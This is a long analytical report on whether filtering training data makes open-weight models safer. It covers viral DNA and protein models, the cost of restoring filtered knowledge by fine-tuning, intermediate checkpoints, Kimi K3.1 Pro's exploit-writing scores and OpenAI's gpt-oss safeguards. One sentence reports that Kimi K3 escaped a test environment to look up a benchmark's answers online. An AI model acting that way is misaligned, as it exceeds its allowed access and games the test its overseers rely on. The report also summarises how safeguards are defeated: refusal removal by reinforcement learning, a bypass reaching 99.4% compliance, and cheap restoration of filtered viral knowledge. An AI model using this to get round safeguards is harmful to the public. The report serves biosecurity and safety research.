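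A third person had moved the other way, from pessimism about filtering to greater optimism. These positions partly overlap. Someone can believe that filtering is worth doing, because it is cheap and resists attack longer than the alternatives, and still agree with O'Brien that it will not stop a determined attacker. The disagreement matters most when a developer has no other safeguard and must decide whether to release the model.

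### Models of DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models offer a second test of filtering. They learn patterns in DNA or proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. Scientists can use them to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein or to propose a new sequence. These models don't answer requests in ordinary language, so they have no refusal training. According to Maiwald and colleagues, data filtering has been the preferred safeguard for them.

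The alternative is to control access. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, notes that Google DeepMind's web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this kind of control.

Evo 2 is an open-weight DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its collaborators. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that leaving them out made the model worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them.

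ESM3-open is the public version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Its developers removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data, along with sequences from select agents, pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates especially strictly. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. For both models, filtering worked as intended at the time of release.

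Several teams have tested whether fine-tuning can undo data filtering. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral genomes its developers had excluded, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with the fine-tuned model, so the experiment can't measure how much of the lost ability came back.

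*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) also reports partial recovery in Evo 2. After brief fine-tuning, the model handled unfamiliar viruses much better if they were closely related to ones in the fine-tuning data. It improved less on more distant relatives, and in one case not significantly.

The researchers also tested how well the model's predictions ranked mutations by their measured effects, using a correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one high-end processor. This brought Evo 2 much closer to a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, although 0.164 is still weak agreement. Evo 2 already contained some useful information about viral mutations before fine-tuning. The filter had removed the viral genomes,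 but what the model learned from the rest of biology still applied to viruses to some extent.

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison by training matching models with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model than ESM3, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models grew, but left most results on other proteins unchanged. From the smallest size to the largest, the average correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in one filtered series, even though that series improved as much as the unfiltered one on non-viral proteins.

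Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The largest model was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 hours on one processor and costing $47 to $79. Performance on non-viral proteins fell slightly, but this would matter little to someone interested only in viruses. Further training on data that the filter had allowed also restored part of the lost performance. EleutherAI found no such recovery when it trained its language models on encyclopaedia text, though that text was much less closely related to the filtered subject.

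Larger models took more computing to restore. The largest took roughly three to six times as much as the next largest, which had less than a quarter as many parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost around $8,000, which many individuals could afford. This projection is very rough, because the cost may rise faster than size and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

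The researchers also caution that their tests measure a model's skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that skill relates to the ability to cause harm. A model with fully restored scores might still be of little help to an attacker. Filtering was easy to reverse in the study, but the results don't establish that reversing it was dangerous. Because of the possible risk, the researchers did not publish the models, the withheld data or the fine-tuning code.

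EleutherAI's data argument for language models is much weaker for biological models. Most of the relevant sequences are already in the public domain, and their labels identify the organisms they came from, so nobody has to pay experts to pick them out of ordinary text. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It adds that language models can now help people remove the safeguards from open biological models.

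In the models Maiwald and colleagues examined, leaving out some virus families mostly affected performance on those families and had little effect on others. Evidently, the models could not easily learn to model a family well without data on it. This gives some reason for optimism, because restricting access to newly collected data on dangerous viruses might limit what future models can do, including models that someone fine-tunes after release. It would do much less about sequences that have been public for years, because people already have copies.

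## What do intermediate checkpoints change?

The fine-tuning attacks described so far started from finished models. When a developer also publishes intermediate checkpoints, users can start from an unfinished model instead, perhaps because it was trained on different data or is easier to train further. Nobody has shown that this makes it easier to restore knowledge of a dangerous subject. But each checkpoint has its own history of training on filtered and unfiltered text, so a developer's claims about filtering the finished model may not hold for earlier checkpoints.

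### What a published series contains

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute published checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and the stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 of them, including several from the last few thousand steps of pretraining. Researchers can use a series like this to compare a model just before and just after its data mix changed.

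Few developers publish this much, and the gaps between checkpoints vary widely. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), Pythia has ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps, while SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, has one every 40,000 steps. Each SmolLM3 gap covers about 94 billion tokens, nearly as many as Olmo 3's whole mid-training stage.

### Which checkpoints a filter covers

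A simple formula gives the amount of hazardous text that remains after filtering:

hazardous tokens left = tokens × hazardous share × (1 − share caught)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer filters a pretraining dataset of 6 trillion tokens, 0.01% of them hazardous, and the filter removes 95% of the hazardous ones. That leaves 30 million of the original 600 million hazardous tokens. The developer then mid-trains on 100 billion unfiltered tokens, 0.1% of them hazardous. This adds 100 million hazardous tokens, over three times as many as the filter missed.

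The table shows how many hazardous tokens the model has been trained on by the end of each stage, depending on where the developer uses the filter.

| Checkpoint | No filter | Pretraining only | Mid-training only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 600 million | 30 million | 600 million | 30 million |
| End of mid-training | 700 million | 130 million | 605 million | 35 million |

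If the developer filters only pretraining, the finished base model has seen more than four times as much hazardous text as the checkpoint from just before mid-training. The amount of hazardous text seen doubles within the first 30 billion tokens of mid-training. A developer that tested only the earlier checkpoint would get a reassuring result that might not hold for the model most people download. Filtering only mid-training achieves little, because the model has already seen 600 million hazardous tokens before mid-training starts.

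The extra 100 million tokens are about a third of what EleutherAI used in its longest fine-tuning attacks. The model may learn less from them when they are mixed with so much other text, but the developer would still be doing some of the training that an attacker would otherwise have to do.

The size of the problem depends on the mid-training mix. In this example, unfiltered mid-training adds more hazardous text than filtered pretraining only if its hazardous share is above 0.03%, three times the share in pretraining. As a rough comparison, EleutherAI's least aggressive filter removed about twice the share of documents from mid-training as from pretraining. If the hazardous share were also twice as high in this example, unfiltered mid-training would add 20 million hazardous tokens, less than the 30 million from filtered pretraining but still a lot for such a short stage. However, the share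 of tokens could differ from the share of documents, and other developers may use less scientific text in mid-training.

The filtered models EleutherAI compared used a filter in both pretraining and mid-training, so it did not test filtering only one stage. Their multiple-choice scores on proxy biology differed by less than three points, whichever filter each stage used. Because EleutherAI published checkpoints from just before mid-training, researchers could now test filtering only pretraining by training a filtered checkpoint on unfiltered mid-training data. This would take 50 billion tokens of training instead of 550 billion.

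A token count also can't show how much a model will learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how well a model learns facts can jump once their share of the training mix passes a threshold. In the example, hazardous text is 200 times as concentrated in unfiltered mid-training as in filtered pretraining. The model might therefore learn much more from the mid-training text than the token counts suggest, particularly if the pretraining share is below the threshold.

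### How long the effect of a document lasts

The order of the data matters too, because a model partly forgets what it trained on earlier. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by repeating the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with some of the text replaced. They matched documents in pairs and inserted one of each pair at random. They compared the new run with the Allen Institute's original, which used the same data apart from the replaced text, and measured how much more probability the model assigned to the inserted documents than to their partners.

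The effect peaked soon after the model saw a document and then faded. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, the effect at its peak made each token about 9% more probable on average, and at most 21% of that effect remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had a much smaller peak effect because the learning rate had fallen, but 82% of it remained. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents had similar effects on the final model. Only the intermediate checkpoints showed how much the model had forgotten. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar forgetting when it replaced whole batches of training data.

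A checkpoint saved soon after the model was trained on a hazardous document may retain more of it than the finished base model does. The difference is small for a document that appeared once in training, and a model that assigns a text higher probability may still be unable to answer questions about it. Repetition makes the effect much larger. Papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted 32 times had about 31 times the effect of papers inserted once.

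The same measurements could help outsiders check a developer's claims about filtering. If a developer says it removed a collection of papers from mid-training, an auditor can compare the finished model with the checkpoint from just before that stage. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 87 matched pairs of documents would give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on such a collection. Comparing the finished model with a separately trained one would require only 14 pairs, but few auditors could afford to train that second model.

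The auditor would also need similar papers that the model had definitely not seen. In the experiment, arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted still became more probable, probably because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. This increase was larger than the extra increase from inserting a paper once. An auditor who ignored it could wrongly accuse a developer of using a paper the developer had removed.

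This method is much less reliable for single documents. Even with the original run as a comparison, the main test identified only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. This gives some protection to people who worry that checkpoints will reveal whether a model trained on their writing. The test worked better on short forum posts, however, when the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

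### Has anyone tracked hazardous knowledge?

No published study appears to have measured hazardous knowledge across a series of pretraining checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues included WMDP, the set of tests containing WMDP-Bio, in their safety evaluation of Olmo 3, but reported the results for post-trained models. EleutherAI compared its filters using models that had finished mid-training. Both projects have published enough checkpoints for a fuller comparison, so someone could run WMDP-Bio on them without training a new model.

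The closest measurements are of how well harmful text can be detected from a model's internal activity, not of the model's hazardous knowledge. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) built such detectors for OLMo 2 7B checkpoints. Their average F1 score rose from 50 after 1 billion tokens of training to 72 after 42 billion and 80 for the finished base model, which had trained on about 5 trillion. About three quarters of the improvement came in the first 1% of training. Hazardous knowledge may not increase as early, because a model can learn to tell threatening text from ordinary text long before it knows much technical biology.

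Behaviour doesn't always improve from one checkpoint to the next either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, from the base model through post-training. On one safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. This fell to 3.0% after training on example answers and was 3.9% for the final assistant. On a second test, the rate was 4.8% for the version trained only on example answers and 9.8% for the final assistant. A developer that publishes the whole series can't assume that the final model's safety results apply to every checkpoint.

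### Are earlier checkpoints easier to train further?

An earlier pretraining checkpoint can be a better starting point for adapting a model than the last one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave several checkpoints of OLMo-1B the same instruction training, adjusting the learning rate for each. Before this training, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. Afterwards, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

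Springer and colleagues think that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its weights. In small models, adding the same amount of random noise did more damage the longer the pretraining had lasted. They also analysed a simplified linear model that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds at least

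2*d*γ²σ

to the error, where *d* is the width of the model and γ is the size of the noise. When σ is less than 2*d*γ², this damage is greater than the benefit, and more pretraining makes the altered model worse.

The OLMo-1B result can't separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of a falling learning rate, because both changed over the same run. To separate them, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. They still found the problem on several tasks, but they did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. It might appear later in larger models, since *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that size delays but does not prevent a related loss of the ability to learn.

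The learning rate itself seems to matter. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on several learning-rate schedules. The larger model with a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best alternative before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above it afterwards. A constant rate also gave the best fine-tuned models when the researchers included mid-training. This suggests that a checkpoint from before the learning rate falls, like Arcee AI's TrueBase, may be a better starting point for some users than the finished base model.

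Other training choices can have similar effects. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, and produced checkpoints that forgot less during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) got better fine-tuned models by penalising large weights more heavily during pretraining. A checkpoint's age is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can adapt it.

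These studies measured general skill, not hazardous knowledge. Springer and colleagues' results mostly concern abilities a model loses during fine-tuning, but someone trying to undo a filter wants the model to learn new facts. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) is more relevant. It found that OLMo 1B got better at learning new knowledge until about 15% of the way through pretraining, then got worse.

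However, earlier checkpoints may forget new facts sooner. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted facts into the training of OLMo-7B at different points and extrapolated how long the gains would last. For text the model had seen repeatedly, it estimated that a checkpoint with 170 billion tokens of pretraining would lose the gain after about 100 billion more tokens, while one with 1.5 trillion would keep it for almost 400 billion. Forgetting matters less to someone who stops training once the model has learned the missing subject, but an early checkpoint is also less capable in general.

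Researchers could run EleutherAI's fine-tuning attack on several checkpoints from one filtered run to find out whether filtering is easier to undo from earlier checkpoints. Without such a test, a developer can't assume that a result for the finished base model also holds for the earlier checkpoints.

### When the filter changes midway

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds its filter only after 3 trillion of the 6 trillion pretraining tokens. The model trains on all 300 million hazardous tokens in the first half and another 15 million in the second. The total of 315 million is more than ten times what it would have been with the filter in place from the start. Later training may weaken the effect of a document that appeared only once, but facts that appeared in many documents are likely to last longer.

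A developer may discover halfway through training that its filter missed a whole topic. Correcting the filter removes that topic only from the remaining data. Checkpoints from before the correction have no protection on the topic, and later ones still contain whatever the model has retained from the earlier data. If the developer has already published the early checkpoints, it can't recall them.

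The danger is probably greatest for checkpoints saved late in pretraining but before the correction, because they have most of the finished model's general ability. A very early checkpoint would need far more training to become useful. Even a late checkpoint lacks the gains from mid-training, which for Olmo 3 included a large improvement in mathematics. A user could add a mid-training stage, but a stage of 100 billion tokens would take over 300 times as much training as EleutherAI's longest attack.

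A developer that waits until the run is over to release checkpoints can test them first and withhold any that the faulty filter affected. It can also use its private copies to repair the model. If the filter failed only in mid-training, the developer can return to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and repeat only mid-training, which in the example is one sixtieth as long as pretraining. If the filter was faulty from the first day of pretraining, no useful checkpoint predates the mistake, and the developer would have to start again.

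There is little direct evidence on how well a late filter works. Sam and colleagues varied when safety material entered pretraining, but their models trained only on safe text until then. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens when a developer adds a filter after training has begun on unfiltered data. A direct test would train several models on the same data, start the filter at a different point in each, and measure each model's knowledge of the filtered subject at the end.

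## How much of the danger comes from training after the base model?

Training after the base model is finished can add dangerous abilities, and it may add most of a model's hacking ability. The clearest public case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made by further training its earlier model, Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%, even though Moonshot had removed security material from the new training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

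### Two models on one foundation

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The files total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about 24 times the size of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. Anyone can download them, but few individuals own hardware that can run them.

Moonshot does not appear to have published K3's base weights, though it did publish those of the earlier K2 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2 Base*). K3's model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*) lists a single model that always reasons before it answers. Moonshot adapted that model to a compact number format from the start of post-training, so the published files can't be the base model. Outsiders therefore can't measure how well K3 could hack before post-training.

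Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Outside tests suggest that this training improved the model's practical work much more than its answers to hard questions. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro scored 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, up from 47% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to complete practical computing tasks by typing commands, the score rose from 13% to 67%.

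### What government testers found in K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on ExploitBench before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable at hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models scored 76.2%. On average, those models reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not reach it in any.

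The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

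K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of work, even though it had been through post-training.

The security company Irregular also tested the model. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. A model needs these skills for any long computing task, and a developer would want to train them into an ordinary coding assistant.

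The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done so much worse at hacking than at general work because Moonshot distilled it from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of hacking. This hypothesis rests on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, and a shortage of suitable training tasks would explain the scores equally well. On either explanation, K3 was weak at hacking because of what Moonshot had trained it on so far, and more training could remove that weakness.

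### Where the new ability came from

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security-related content mixed into the general mid-training data and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is a generous reading, since someone chose to include the security tasks, although they may have been meant for defensive work.

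A document filter can handle the mid-training content in the usual way. Reinforcement learning is different because the model writes much of its own training material. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. The model can discover a method that isn't in any document the developer collected, so a document filter can't catch it. The developer can only choose which tasks to include and what to reward.

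Moonshot removed security-related data from both mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks. K3 had presumably been through mid-training already, so the company probably gave it another round before the new reinforcement learning. If so, Moonshot filtered only the new data, and K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

### What the removal achieved

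Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with normal protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. The table shows the results alongside those from Artificial Analysis, which tested the hosted model at its October launch.

| Test | Run by | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro as released | K3.1 Pro with security data | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
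|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal exploit test | Moonshot | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | Artificial Analysis | 58% | 95% | n/a | n/a |
| Cyber Index (combined security score) | Artificial Analysis | 41% | 64% | n/a | 57% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computing) | Artificial Analysis | 13% | 67% | n/a | n/a |

The model gained 57.2 points over K3 with the security data and 47.7 points without it, so removing that data prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

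That fraction may understate the effect, because scores have little room to rise as they approach 100%. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. A common way to allow for the ceiling is to compare log-odds,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of tasks solved. By this measure the removal prevented about 27% of the improvement, which still leaves nearly three quarters of it.

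The test may also have been very small. All four scores fit a set of 21 tasks, of which K3 would have solved 7, the released model 17, DeepSeek's model 18 and the version with security data 19. Any multiple of 21 fits too, so Moonshot may have used a larger set. But if there were only 21 tasks, the measured effect of the removal is only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

The score also depends heavily on which software the test uses. K3 gained full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's 41. An 81.0% score on Moonshot's test therefore can't show how K3.1 Pro would do against Chrome, or how far it trails the US models that AISI and CAISI tested.

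### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

EleutherAI's filter targeted particular biological facts, but hacking depends less on particular facts. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program misbehaves, test an idea and try again when it fails. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs. Filtering out everything that teaches these skills would leave a developer with a poor coding assistant, and coding is a large part of what Moonshot sells.

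Moonshot's test, like EleutherAI's open-book test, gave the model much of the information it needed. A closed-book test of security facts might have shown a larger effect from the removal, but it would be a worse measure of what an attacker could do, since an attacker can usually supply the source code of open-source software.

These results don't prove that ordinary coding practice accounts for all of the model's remaining ability to write exploits. Moonshot's filter probably missed some security material, and K3 may have learned a lot about security in its original pretraining. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to remove security material from every stage, including pretraining, and then give the model the same general coding tasks. If the model still learned to write exploits, filtering could do little about this ability at any stage. If it didn't, Moonshot's modest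 result would mostly be evidence that the company started filtering too late.

The experiment would be expensive because it would need a large model. A small one might not solve any of the tasks, with or without the filter. This is one reason to value Moonshot's comparison despite its flaws. Maier calls the comparison rare, and K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in EleutherAI's experiments.

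### Moonshot's case for release

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that cyber capabilities should spread gradually. It also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old code that rarely gets a security review.

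Some evidence supports the argument about defence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it in July. Removing security data may hurt defenders by making models worse at finding the flaws they want to fix.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Constantin notes that K3 attracted scrutiny in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, a week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, and the article doesn't show that it influenced Moonshot.

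The aim itself is weaker than it sounds, because it compares an open model with closed ones, whose providers can block requests and ban users. AISI and CAISI had to switch off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and most customers never get that version. An open model can therefore stay behind the frontier and still give the public more help with hacking than any closed model does. The rule also sets no limit on how much damage an open model could do, so as closed models improve, it allows open ones to become more dangerous at the same pace.

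Outsiders can't check whether K3.1 Pro meets the standard on Moonshot's internal test, and independent results conflict with some of Moonshot's. Moonshot's scores put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model, while Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index puts K3.1 Pro seven points ahead. The two comparisons may have used different versions of the DeepSeek model. If the index is right, K3.1 Pro did extend the frontier among open-weight models. AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and warned that their growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

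### What outsiders have tested since

Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The critic who answered Kyle O'Brien had expected the company to release a less capable model than the one it was demonstrating. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the published model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active, the same as K3, so Moonshot evidently did not substitute a smaller model. Repeating Artificial Analysis's October tests on the downloaded weights would show whether they are also as capable as the hosted version.

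The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the model's refusals within a week. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass. Moonshot appears to have trained K3.1 Pro to refuse much more firmly than K3, although the two sets of tests used different requests. That improvement gives little protection against anyone who looks for a bypass. These figures measure how often the model complied, so they add nothing to what the earlier tests showed about its hacking skill.

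Moonshot has not reported whether fine-tuning the released model on security material would bring it back to 90.5%, or how much training that would take. This is the most useful missing result, since it would show how easily someone could restore what Moonshot removed. Moonshot could run this test more easily than anyone else, because it has both versions and the data it left out. Recovery may be quick, since the released model already has most of the ability.

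### When the earlier model is already public

The filter on K3.1 Pro can affect only what the new release adds. People who downloaded K3 in July already have a model that solves a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks and offered no effective resistance in the government tests. They also have the starting point from which Moonshot reached 90.5%. A group with enough money and skill could add its own security training to K3, and the filter on K3.1 Pro would not stop it.

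Few groups could afford to repeat all of Moonshot's reinforcement learning, but they no longer need to, because the public K3.1 Pro weights already contain the results of the general training, including the improvement in long computing tasks. Someone who wanted a better hacking model could start from those weights and train only on security. The filter therefore matters most for people who use the weights as they are, who get a model that solves 81.0% of the tasks instead of 90.5%.

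How much risk the release added depends on the model it is compared with. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro's solve rate was nearly 48 percentage points higher than that of K3, which was already public. It scored no higher than DeepSeek's model on the same test, and seven points higher on the Cyber Index. A developer can make almost any release look harmless by comparing it with a strong enough rival, and each new release gives the next developer a stronger model to use for comparison.

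### What pretraining data can't settle

K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pretraining, but one solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as the other, so in this case the pretraining data did not by itself determine the potential for misuse. Pretraining gave the models a foundation in code and computing, which later training turned into an ability to attack real software. The exact contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown, because Moonshot also changed the mid-training data and published no scores for models with security material removed from only one stage.

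Hacking may be an extreme case of danger that comes from post-training. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can easily check the result. A program can check almost immediately whether an exploit worked, but it can't do the same for a laboratory procedure. Post-training is therefore less likely to supply missing facts about dangerous biology, and pretraining filters should have a more lasting effect in that field. Post-training can still make a model much better at searching the literature and planning long projects, which would help with biology too.

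For hacking, a base model could be less dangerous to publish than the version with further training. It has no refusal training, but FAR.AI's results suggest that refusals would not hold back a determined attacker for long. It also lacks the practice at long tasks that Moonshot spent so much computation on, and adding that practice takes a user far more computation than removing refusals. Any safety advantage disappears if someone else does this training and publishes the result. So even when a base model scores low on hacking, the developer still has to estimate how much a well-funded group could improve it through reinforcement learning.

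## Why did OpenAI publish only post-trained weights for gpt-oss?

OpenAI's announcement, model card, safety paper and help page for gpt-oss give no reason for keeping the base models private. Its staff don't appear to have published one either, although an employee may have commented on social media. OpenAI most likely withheld the base models because it wanted to release a finished product that refused harmful requests by default. Withholding them probably did little to stop determined attackers, who can remove the refusals from the published models.

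### What OpenAI released in August 2025

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the plan in March, but heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that the company postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns. The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including commercially.

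OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a post-training process similar to that of o4-mini, one of the company's hosted reasoning models. OpenAI released the weights along with the tokenizer, software for the chat format and some example tools. It did not release the training data or any checkpoint from before post-training.

Turing Post noted at the time that the base models were missing, and the language models listed on OpenAI's Hugging Face page include no base version. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry marks base weights as available and links to Hugging Face, but it has probably counted the post-trained weights as base weights.

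### What the two safeguards do

OpenAI's first safeguard was to reuse GPT-4o's pretraining filters, but its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does not specify which topics they cover.

The card has much more detail on refusal training. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It then used other models to grade whether the replies were unsafe. On an older set of requests for help with violent illegal activity, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe replies. On a harder set, modelled on long real conversations, 81.7% of its replies to such requests were safe, but only 69.2% were safe for non-violent illegal activity. The hosted o4-mini scored 84.5% and 65.8%, so the unaltered open model was about as safe as a commercial one.

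When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, 97.9% to 99.3% of the larger model's replies were safe, depending on the subject. New jailbreaks may work better, as FAR.AI's simple bypass did against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to put a company's standing instructions ahead of a user's, so that a business can set its own limits, but this worked less well. In one test, users tried to make the model say a phrase that its instructions told it to withhold. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that a business may therefore be less able to block jailbreaks by writing stricter instructions, though it can fine-tune the model to resist those it encounters.

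### Testing the model without its refusals

These scores describe the model as OpenAI published it, but anyone can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and four colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a capable attacker trained it further, and whether it would let people do more than they already could with existing models.

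The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra post-training, which the researchers call malicious fine-tuning, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity. They did not fine-tune for the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from High there and that a little more training would not change this.

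They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An attacker with these resources could therefore undo refusal training.

### Results in biology

For the biology version, the researchers added training with a web browser and specialised data. The table compares it with human experts, a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

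| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek |
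| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher |

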